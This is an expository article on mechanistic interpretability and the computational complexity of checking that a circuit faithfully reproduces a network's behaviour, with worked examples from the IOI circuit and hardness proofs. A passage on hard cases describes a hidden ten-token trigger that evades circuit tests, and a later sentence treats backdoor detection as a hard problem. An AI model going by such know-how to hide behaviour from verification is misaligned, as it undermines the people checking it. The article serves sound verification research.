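# Checking in polynomial time that a proposed circuit implements a neural network's behaviour

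## Networks as graphs, circuits as subgraphs, and what polynomial time means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field often pick a narrow behaviour of a network, such as ending a certain kind of sentence with the right name, and propose that a small part of the network, called a circuit, is responsible for it. How hard this is to check depends on exactly what they propose. A computer can quickly confirm that the circuit and the whole network give the same answers on a thousand listed sentences, but confirming that they agree on every possible input is much harder. Unless the network has some structure that a checker can exploit, nobody knows a method that stays feasible as networks grow, and there are good theoretical reasons to doubt that one exists.

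### Drawing a network as a graph

The easiest network to draw as a graph is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum s, often max(0, s), which turns negative sums into zero. The network's computation graph has a node for every neuron and an arrow for every weight. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a computation graph more generally as a directed graph without cycles in which each node is an operation, and an edge from u to v means that v takes the output of u as one of its inputs.

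Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, have more varied nodes. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. These running vectors make up the residual stream. In every layer a set of attention heads takes the stream as input. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and the ones before it (researchers say that the head "attends" to them) and brings over information from there. An MLP block then processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks never overwrite the stream; they add to it. If xᵢ is the stream that enters attention layer i, and hᵢⱼ is the j-th head of that layer, the stream leaves the heads as

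xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ),

in the notation of Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

The input to a late head is a sum with one term for each earlier component, so a researcher can draw a separate edge for each term. This is one of several ways to draw the graph that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. All are equivalent as descriptions of what the network computes, but they differ in size. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Connecting every component to every later one, and splitting each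 head's input into queries, keys and values, gives a graph with 32,491 edges. Queries and keys together determine where the head attends, and values determine what it brings over. Another drawing separates every path from input to output. Even without the three-way split, GPT-2 small has 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷, because at each layer a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and through the MLP block or not. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes it intractable to evaluate them one by one.

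The choice of nodes also limits what can count as a circuit. If the nodes are whole heads, no circuit can contain half of what a head does, even if the other half has nothing to do with the behaviour. Heads and MLP blocks are the most common choice, but some researchers use whole layers, and others use sparse features (directions in the activations that are each active on few inputs). *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses neurons as nodes. A finer graph allows more precise claims but has many more possible circuits. GPT-2 small's heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, roughly 2 × 10⁴³, while the number of subsets of the model's 32,491 edges has 9,781 digits.

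### Why a subgraph does not run by itself

Shi and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that includes the input and output nodes and some of the edges connecting them. The complement is the remaining edges and their nodes. This definition specifies what the circuit contains, but not yet how to run it.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a + 3b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of two earlier neurons, and the circuit keeps the edge from a but drops the edge from b. The formula still contains b, so computing the neuron's output requires a number in its place.

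Ablation means filling such slots with values that carry no information about the current input. Zero ablation puts in 0. Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation puts in the component's activation on some other input, typically a "corrupted" version of the prompt with a key word changed. If a and b are both 1 on the current input, the full neuron outputs 4. Zero ablation of b changes the output to 1. Mean ablation changes it to 2.5 if b averages 0.5, and resample ablation changes it to 1.6 if b was 0.2 on the other input. The same subgraph therefore defines three different functions, so a claim about "the circuit's output" is incomplete unless the researcher names the replacement rule.

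Resample ablation is also called activation patching, though Shi and colleagues use that name for any replacement value, including zero. Wang and colleagues argue against zero ablation because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of built-in constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range. They remove what varies across the reference inputs and preserve what stays constant, so the choice of reference inputs, like the choice of ablation method, can change a circuit's test scores considerably.

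### The running example: indirect object identification

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team generated its prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

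They scored each answer by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This logit difference is positive whenever the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a difference of 3.56, GPT-2 small's average over 100,000 prompts, makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. GPT-2 small is tiny by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the model, 79.7%, presumably because it requires the right name to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, not only the other name.

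A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* has 28 heads, also in seven classes.)

| Class of heads | What the heads do, according to Wang and colleagues |
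|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token right after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | Send the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token heads copied |
| S-Inhibition (4 heads) | At the end of the prompt, make the Name Movers attend less to both occurrences of "John" |
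| Name Mover (3 heads) | Copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover (2 heads) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Take over the copying when a researcher ablates the Name Movers |

The Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely, and the Backup Name Movers do not normally copy the name. A description of how the model produces "Mary" on an ordinary run could leave out both classes.

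The nodes in this circuit are pairs of a head and a token position, so a head can belong to the circuit at the end of the prompt and to the complement everywhere else. The 26 heads at their positions make up 1.1% of all such pairs. The team used mean ablation, with replacement values averaged over prompts from the same templates that contain three unrelated names and therefore have no right answer. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved too much information, such as the fact that one name occurs twice.

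The figure of 1.1% makes the circuit look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues ablated only heads and left every MLP block running. Removing any single MLP block other than the first did little harm to performance on the task, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do it. The 26 heads in the paper's circuit therefore work with twelve MLP blocks whose part in the behaviour the paper does not explain.

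### Polynomial time, and problems that seem to need more

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, n, which is the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a working definition of "feasible". The definition is rough, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, but exponential growth is far faster than small powers like n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

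Running a transformer on one prompt takes polynomial time, even if some of its activations are replaced, but running it on every possible prompt does not. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10⁶⁵ possible prompts of fourteen tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by 50,257.

Trying every possibility is of course a crude method, and for many problems a cleverer one exists. The standard example of a problem where nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time is Boolean satisfiability. Take this formula, in which each variable is either true or false, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

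(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

Three variables allow eight assignments, and each of the three brackets rules out exactly one, leaving five. The first bracket is false when all three variables are false, the second when x and y are true and z is false, and the third when x is false and y and z are true.

NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can verify in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. If setting x to true and the other variables to false does so, that assignment is a certificate, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

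If we ask whether every assignment makes the formula true, the answer is "no", and the assignment with all three variables false is a short certificate for that answer. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. A "yes" answer would need an argument that covers all the assignments, and nobody knows how to keep such arguments short for every formula.

We can also ask how many assignments make the formula true, and here the answer is five. Such counting problems form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). The count also answers the other two questions, since a formula is satisfiable if the count is above zero and always true if the count is 2ⁿ. Counting is therefore at least as hard as either. It can be hard even when satisfiability is easy to decide. With at most two variables per bracket, satisfiability has a polynomial-time algorithm, but none is known for counting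 the solutions.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, even with three variables per bracket, and so is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, uses the Facebook example and puts the number of such interchangeable problems in the tens of thousands. Hardness for coNP and #P works the same way, and a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem that is hard for any of the three classes would imply P = NP. Hardness concerns the worst case, so a good program can still solve many instances of an NP-hard problem in seconds.

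Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled several related questions. In October Anthropic and OpenAI both published disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability with three variables per bracket takes exponential time. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that there are now algorithms that take about 2^(εn) steps for any ε above zero, which is still more than polynomial. This has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. In November the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computing with additions and multiplications.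 After that result, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Most of his colleagues also expect the two classes to differ, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

### Finding a circuit and checking one

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found. Other researchers have automated the search. Both approaches have to search an enormous number of candidate circuits. A checker is given a single subgraph, along with the network, the replacement rule, the score, and a statement of the inputs for which the claim should hold, and has to decide whether it does. The statistical tests of Shi and colleagues are checks in this sense, because they start from a given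 circuit and do not search for a better one.

Checking a proposed circuit can be hard even when the circuit is complete. A Sudoku can take an hour to fill in but only seconds to check, because the verifier can look at all 81 squares and the list of rules is short. A claim about a circuit, however, can cover more inputs than anyone could ever run. If the claim is that the circuit and the network agree on all of them, it has the same form as the coNP question about the formula. A single input on which they differ refutes the claim, but no one knows of an equally short certificate that would confirm it for every network.

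## What it means for a circuit to implement a behaviour

When researchers say that a circuit "implements" a behaviour, they can mean three things. The first is faithfulness, which means that the circuit's output matches the model's. The second is that the output is correct by a standard that doesn't refer to the model, such as "returns the largest number in the list". The third is a role claim about what particular parts of the circuit compute, for example that one head detects the repeated name and another copies a name to the output. Any of these can be true while another is false.

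### Matching the model, being right, and working as described

A network with a single hidden neuron can return the larger of two numbers a and b by computing b + max(0, a − b). The neuron outputs the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if a is not larger. A network that computes a + max(0, b − a) gives the same answer for every pair of numbers, but its neuron outputs the amount by which b exceeds a, or zero if b is not larger. Comparing the two networks' answers therefore cannot show that their neurons compute different things.

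Now suppose that training produced b + 0.9 · max(0, a − b). The neuron still computes the excess of a over b, so the role claim holds, but for a = 10 and b = 0 the network returns 9 instead of the correct 10. A faithful circuit must reproduce this error, so a circuit that returns 10 is unfaithful even though its answer is correct.

Trained networks show the same gaps. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a typical model fails on some 13,000 of them, and a circuit that always returned the maximum would be unfaithful to the model on those inputs. When the team zero-ablated a part of the attention computation that depends on the numbers'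 positions, average accuracy was 99.93%. This is good evidence that the task does not need that part, but it does not show whether the ablated models make the same mistakes as the intact ones.

Role claims can contradict each other when the outputs give no reason to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams studied the same model and proposed incompatible mechanisms that had both seemed valid.

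The IOI circuit supplies an example of a circuit that outscores its model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted a sentence such as "Mary was happy." before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that drops every repeated name has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. The team ran the model and the circuit of Wang and colleagues on 200 prompts of each kind:

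| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit is almost always right on the altered prompts. It is a poor description of the model because it is right more often than the model is. Most of the circuit's heads attend to nearly the same places as on ordinary prompts, so the claims about their roles largely hold even though the circuit is not faithful to the model.

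### Filling in the blanks

A claim of faithfulness has six blanks: the model, the circuit, the inputs, the replacement rule, the output measure and the tolerance. With all of them filled, the claim about the IOI circuit could read:

> GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on prompts from the 15 templates changes by at most 0.5 if, at each token position, every head outside the circuit outputs its average over three-name prompts from the same template.

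This claim is true. Wang and colleagues measured a change of 0.46 from the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the score. With a tolerance of 0.4, the claim would be false. They did not fix a tolerance in advance, so the reader has to decide whether 87% is close enough. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a paper on finding circuits in image models, includes the tolerance in its definition as a number ε.

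The choice of output measure matters as much. The logit difference involves only two tokens, so a circuit could match the model's logit difference exactly while making "the" far more probable than either name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead measures faithfulness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and separately records how often the circuit predicts the right token.

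Even the replacement rule changes what the circuit has to do. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of a corrupted IOI prompt in which a random name replaces one of the originals. The circuit then has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

### Some inputs, most inputs, every input

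Let s be the score and let d(x) = |s(C(x)) − s(M(x))| be the gap between circuit C and model M on input x. The same tolerance ε then gives three claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| Local | d(x) ≤ ε for each of the listed inputs x₁, …, xₙ |
| Average-case | d(x) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for x drawn from a distribution D |
| Global | d(x) ≤ ε for every possible input x |

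*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies local and global claims with a tolerance of zero, so C(x) must equal M(x) exactly. A global claim implies the local claim for any list and the average-case claim for any distribution. A local claim implies nothing about inputs outside its list. An average-case claim with δ = 0.01 allows failures on 1% of prompts, and these could all be of one kind, such as every prompt that contains a certain name.

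Many papers report the mean of d(x) instead of a probability. Because d is never negative, a small mean limits how common large gaps can be. If the mean is 0.1, at most 10% of prompts can have a gap of 1 or more. But a small mean does not limit the gap on any given prompt. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit faithful on a distribution is also faithful, up to the same tolerance, on every subset of it. This is true if the tolerance holds on every prompt, but it can fail if the tolerance holds only on average. If a circuit matches the model exactly on 99 prompts and misses by 5 on the hundredth, the mean gap is 0.05, but on the subset containing only the hundredth prompt it is 5.

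### The normalised faithfulness score

A raw score is hard to read without knowing what the model would score with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues therefore define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the output measure and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with all its components ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same formula with mean ablation and the logit difference.

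Suppose the model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 1. A circuit that scores 3.4 has f = 2.4/3 = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the score that full ablation removes. A circuit that scores 4.6 has f = 3.6/3 = 1.2, and one that scores 0.7 has f = −0.1, which is worse than the empty circuit.

Faithfulness values above 1 are common because models contain components that work against the right answer, as *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) points out. For example, leaving the Negative Name Movers out of an IOI circuit should raise its score. A value far above 1 is therefore as much a warning as one far below it. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how a small model processes sentences that are ambiguous at first, like "After the politician signed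 the bill". One of their circuits had a faithfulness of 3.48 and another 0.20, and they concluded from these values that both circuits were missing important features.

Whether f = 1.2 is better than f = 1 depends on which claim the researcher wants to support. Mueller and colleagues found that papers used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it follows the model, so they split it into two scores. Both use the values of f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The area under the curve of f against circuit size measures performance, so values of f above 1 raise the score. The area between that curve and the line f = 1 measures distance from the model, so a value above 1 counts the same as a value equally far below it.

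The formula also leaves open when to take the average. Here are invented logit differences for four prompts on which the empty circuit scores 0:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 1.125 | 2.5 |

Averaging first and then dividing gives f = 4/4 = 1, a perfect score, even though the circuit picks the wrong name on prompt 2, because the errors have opposite signs and cancel. Dividing first gives 1.125, which is hardly more informative, and the ratio can become very large when the model's logit difference is small. If the model's difference on some prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100. The mean gap of 2.5 is the only one of these summaries that shows how badly the circuit does, and Shi and colleagues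 use a gap of this kind.

Arora and colleagues average over prompts before taking the ratio. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) does the same, so a circuit scores 1 when it recovers the model's mean outcome. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) instead computes a ratio for each prompt and then averages. Errors that cancel across prompts are a problem in practice. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, with a few ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

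### Hard cases

The whole network is a circuit under the usual definition. Its complement is empty, so there is nothing to ablate, and it agrees with the model on every input. Adolfi and colleagues call it a trivial sufficient circuit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that, for a single input, a full trace of the computation is always available and proves that the network gives that output, but is neither concise nor illuminating. It seems best to accept that the whole network implements the behaviour and to require smallness separately, either by bounding the circuit's size or by requiring it to be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous.

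A rare trigger is more troublesome. Suppose a model handles IOI prompts normally unless they begin with a particular string of ten unusual tokens, in which case it outputs the wrong name. The components that recognise the string are in the complement, and the reference prompts used for ablation never contain it. The circuit then gives the right name on every tested prompt and also on the triggered one, where the model does not. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a test on a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The local claim is true, the average-case claim is true for any reasonable δ, and the global claim is false. The same three results hold if the model is right on the triggered prompt and the circuit is wrong. Adolfi and colleagues relate this gap to interpretability illusions, in which a circuit looks faithful on a dataset but is not faithful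 beyond it.

Mean ablation can give a perfect score to a circuit that lacks an essential part. Let the model's output be u · v, where u is +1 or −1 depending on which name is correct, and v is 1 if a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so v is always 1. Take a circuit that contains u but not v, and compute the averages over IOI prompts, half with each sign of u. Ablation sets v to its average, 1, so the circuit outputs u · 1, exactly like the model. The empty circuit outputs 0 · 1 = 0, so subtracting this baseline does not reveal the problem, and a test with the correct sign of u as its target gives f = 1. The part that detects repetition is in the complement, but its average still supplies the 1 that the circuit needs. If the averages come from prompts with three different names, v becomes 0, the circuit outputs 0, and f drops to 0.

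The circuit u accounts for the model's choice of name once a repetition is given. Miller and colleagues argue that the right test in such cases depends on which task the researcher has in mind. They recommend mean ablation for finding the circuit that picks the right name in a context that already calls for a name, and zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all. A researcher who tests with v fixed at 1 cannot then claim to have explained how the model detects repetition.

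Ablation can also steer a circuit towards the right answer by removing a misleading signal, which is why the IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition take their input at the second "John". When Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on the altered prompts, they mean-ablated the corresponding path from the second "Mary". Later heads therefore received the signal that "John" was repeated without the competing signal about "Mary". One S-Inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names in the full model but attends mostly to "John" in the circuit.

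### Whether matching outputs is enough

Some philosophers and computer scientists object that a system can match an algorithm's outputs without implementing the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Changing the second result from yes to no reverses the final answer. On their view, a network implements this algorithm only if, for each such change, some operation on the network has the same effect. They use the theory of causal abstraction to make this condition precise. A table of stored answers would always give the right output, but it fails the condition because it has no intermediate result to change.

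Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states will do, almost anything implements almost any program. Circuits only partly avoid this problem, because a circuit consists of the model's own components with their own weights. The argument applies with more force to the labels that researchers attach to those components, but these labels can be tested. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose value is supposed to exceed some threshold exactly when a token is a variable containing a string. If that is the neuron's role, replacing a value above the threshold with any other normal value above it should leave performance unchanged.

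The stricter standard also has problems. Taken literally, it implies that a network that follows an algorithm except for one mistake implements a slightly different algorithm, one that includes the mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for instance because it predicts more. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Unless researchers restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, causal abstraction becomes as trivial as the accounts it was meant to replace.

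Adolfi and colleagues note that people disagree about what mechanistic understanding is, and focus instead on what a circuit allows someone to do: describe or explain a behaviour briefly, and predict or control it precisely. Different uses call for different circuits, but none of these uses requires a theory of what it is to implement an algorithm. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself can stand in for the model when a researcher wants predictions. If some neurons belong to every such circuit, ablating them is guaranteed to break the behaviour in all of those circuits. If patching certain neurons produces a chosen output, the researcher can use them to steer the model.

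A faithful circuit is enough to predict the model's behaviour on familiar inputs. Control is harder, because it depends on what the model does after someone has changed it. For example, ablating the Name Movers in the IOI circuit does little to stop GPT-2 small from producing "Mary". When Wang and colleagues did so, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over.

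## Which checks run in polynomial time and which do not

A local claim takes little computation to check. For each listed input, the checker runs the model and the circuit once each and compares their outputs. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and uses roughly two arithmetic operations per weight on every token, so running both model and circuit on a thousand prompts of fifteen tokens takes about 7 trillion operations. A graphics processor can do this in about a second. Mean ablation adds one run for every reference prompt. The total number of operations grows in proportion to the length of the list and is polynomial in the size of the network.

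This holds only because the network has no loops. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) studied networks modelled on brains, in which a neuron's output can loop back to the same neuron. Deciding whether the output neuron in such a network ever becomes active after a single pulse to the input neuron is PSPACE-complete, even if every neuron has at most six connections. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and it contains both NP and coNP. Even one run of such a network may be infeasible. An MLP or a transformer finishes each run after a fixed number of layers, so checking a claim about the next fifty tokens takes at most fifty runs per prompt.

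### Why agreement on every input is coNP-complete

For a global claim, the checker gets a model M, a circuit C and the replacement values, and has to decide whether C(x) = M(x) for every input x. If each input is a list of n bits, this problem is coNP-complete.

It belongs to coNP because a single input on which the two differ refutes the claim, and one run of each verifies it.

The hardness proof translates logical formulas into networks. Take the formula from the discussion of satisfiability above:

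(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each bracket a neuron that outputs 1 if the bracket is false and 0 otherwise:

- a = max(0, 1 − x − y − z)
- b = max(0, x + y − z − 1)
- c = max(0, y + z − x − 1)

For example, neuron b is 1 only if x = y = 1 and z = 0, the one assignment that makes the second bracket false. Another neuron, f = max(0, 1 − a − b − c), outputs 1 if no bracket is false, that is, if the assignment satisfies the formula. A formula with m brackets needs m + 1 neurons, so the translation is fast.

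We now add an idle path, a chain of neurons from x to the output that always carries 0. The chain can, for example, start with max(0, x − 1), which is 0 because x is at most 1, and pass this value along. The model's output is f plus the value arriving by the idle path.

Suppose the circuit is the idle path alone. Its complement consists of a, b, c and f, and zero ablation sets all four to 0. The circuit therefore outputs 0 on every input, while the model outputs 1 on every assignment that satisfies the formula. Here five of the eight assignments satisfy it, so the circuit and the model disagree on those five. In general, they agree on every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time checker for global claims would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

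Using mean or resample ablation instead of zero ablation does not make the check easier. It is easy to find an assignment that makes the first bracket false, and f is 0 on it. If that assignment is the only reference input, both methods replace f with 0, just as zero ablation does. Averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs would make the check harder, because the replacement value would then be the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard to compute.

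Allowing a tolerance does not help either. The gap between circuit and model is either 0 or 1, and multiplying the weight from f to the output by 1,000 makes the gap 0 or 1,000. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, s), stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the same for the weaker requirement that both networks always rank the same answer first.

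### Inputs that are real numbers

Image models take real numbers as inputs, which complicates both halves of the proof. A counterexample might have infinitely many digits, so it is no longer obvious that a short one exists. The standard solution is to use the pattern of switched-on neurons as the certificate. Once that pattern is fixed, every neuron computes a linear function of the input, so checking whether some input fits the pattern and produces different outputs is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces this argument to a 1985 theorem about formulas of real addition.

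The hardness half fails at x = y = z = ½. There a, b and c are all 0, so f is 1. The same happens for every formula with three variables per bracket, including unsatisfiable ones. Wurm's network avoids this by counting a variable as true only above ½ and its negation as true only below ½. At exactly ½ neither is true, so the variable adds nothing to any bracket. More generally, rounding an input to zeros and ones never lowers the network's count of true brackets. The final neuron is active only if the count exceeds m − 1, so a real input can activate it only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

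Wurm compares this network with one that always outputs 0, which gives a short proof of the known result that equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Comparing a circuit with its model is a special case of this problem, so it cannot be harder. It is also no easier, because the idle path places the constant network inside the model.

Checking equivalence is one of several hard problems that concern all of a network's inputs. An older one is deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer.

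### Counting the disagreements

In the network built from a formula, the number of inputs on which the circuit and model disagree equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, so counting disagreements exactly is #P-hard. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses a similar translation to prove that counting the inputs for which a network meets a specification is #P-hard, even for binarised networks.

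With at most two variables per bracket, satisfiability is easy but counting is still hard, so an average-case claim can be harder to settle exactly than a global one. Suppose a program could decide, for any k, whether the circuit and model disagree on at most k of the 2ⁿ inputs. Binary search over k would then find the exact number of disagreements in about n runs. So no polynomial-time method can decide exactly whether they agree on at least 99% of inputs, unless P = NP. Researchers instead estimate the share from a random sample, which is faster but gives an approximate answer with a small chance of error.

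### When every replacement value has to work

So far the replacement values have been fixed in advance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a stricter requirement called patching robustness. The circuit runs on a listed input x, while the rest of the model takes the activations it would have on another input z. For every z in a given domain, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance of the model's output on x. This amounts to checking resample ablation for every corrupted input in the domain.

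A claim of this kind can be coNP-hard to check even when it concerns a single input x. In the formula network, for example, let the circuit be the idle path and x an assignment that makes one bracket false. The model outputs 0 on x, while the circuit outputs f(z) when the complement's activations are taken from z. The two outputs agree for every z exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Requiring agreement for every pair (x, z) does not move the problem to a higher complexity class, because a single pair is still a short counterexample. Hadad and colleagues use this in practice by joining the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, feeding the copy activations from the model, and passing the combined network to an ordinary verification program as a single query.

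### What this means for finding circuits

Finding a circuit requires choosing one as well as checking it, so the complexity of the search depends partly on the complexity of the check. Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for a sufficient circuit of limited size, meaning a set of neurons that reproduces the model's output when the others are zero-ablated. For a single given input, deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the circuit itself is a certificate that one run can verify.

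The proof uses the problem of finding a group of mutual friends, such as the 300 Facebook users mentioned earlier. The network has one input neuron, a neuron for each user, a neuron for each friendship and one output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if the circuit includes both of its users' neurons, and the output neuron needs 44,850 active friendship neurons, the number of pairs among 300 people. A circuit of at most 45,152 neurons can therefore reproduce the model's output only if it contains the neurons for 300 users who are all friends.

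If the circuit has to work on every input, the search becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some object passes a test for every member of a second, usually enormous collection, in this case whether some circuit works on all inputs. The circuit is a short certificate for a "yes" answer, but verifying it means answering the coNP-complete question above. Adolfi and colleagues' hardness proof starts from formulas that consist of many terms joined by "or" and are true for every assignment. Deciding whether some k of the terms are enough to keep such a formula always true is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and the proof uses a network in which choosing neurons corresponds to choosing terms. Wurm places a form of backdoor detection in the same class, namely deciding whether some patch of pixel values forces a network to give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows.

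Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for two other searches. One looks for a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the model's output. The other looks for a small set of neurons to patch. When these neurons take their activations from an input y and all the others take theirs from an input x, the network should produce its output for y. The following table gives their results for searching, with the complexity of checking one given set added for comparison.

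| Property of the set of neurons | Find one, listed inputs | Find one, all inputs | Check one, listed inputs | Check one, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Ablating it changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
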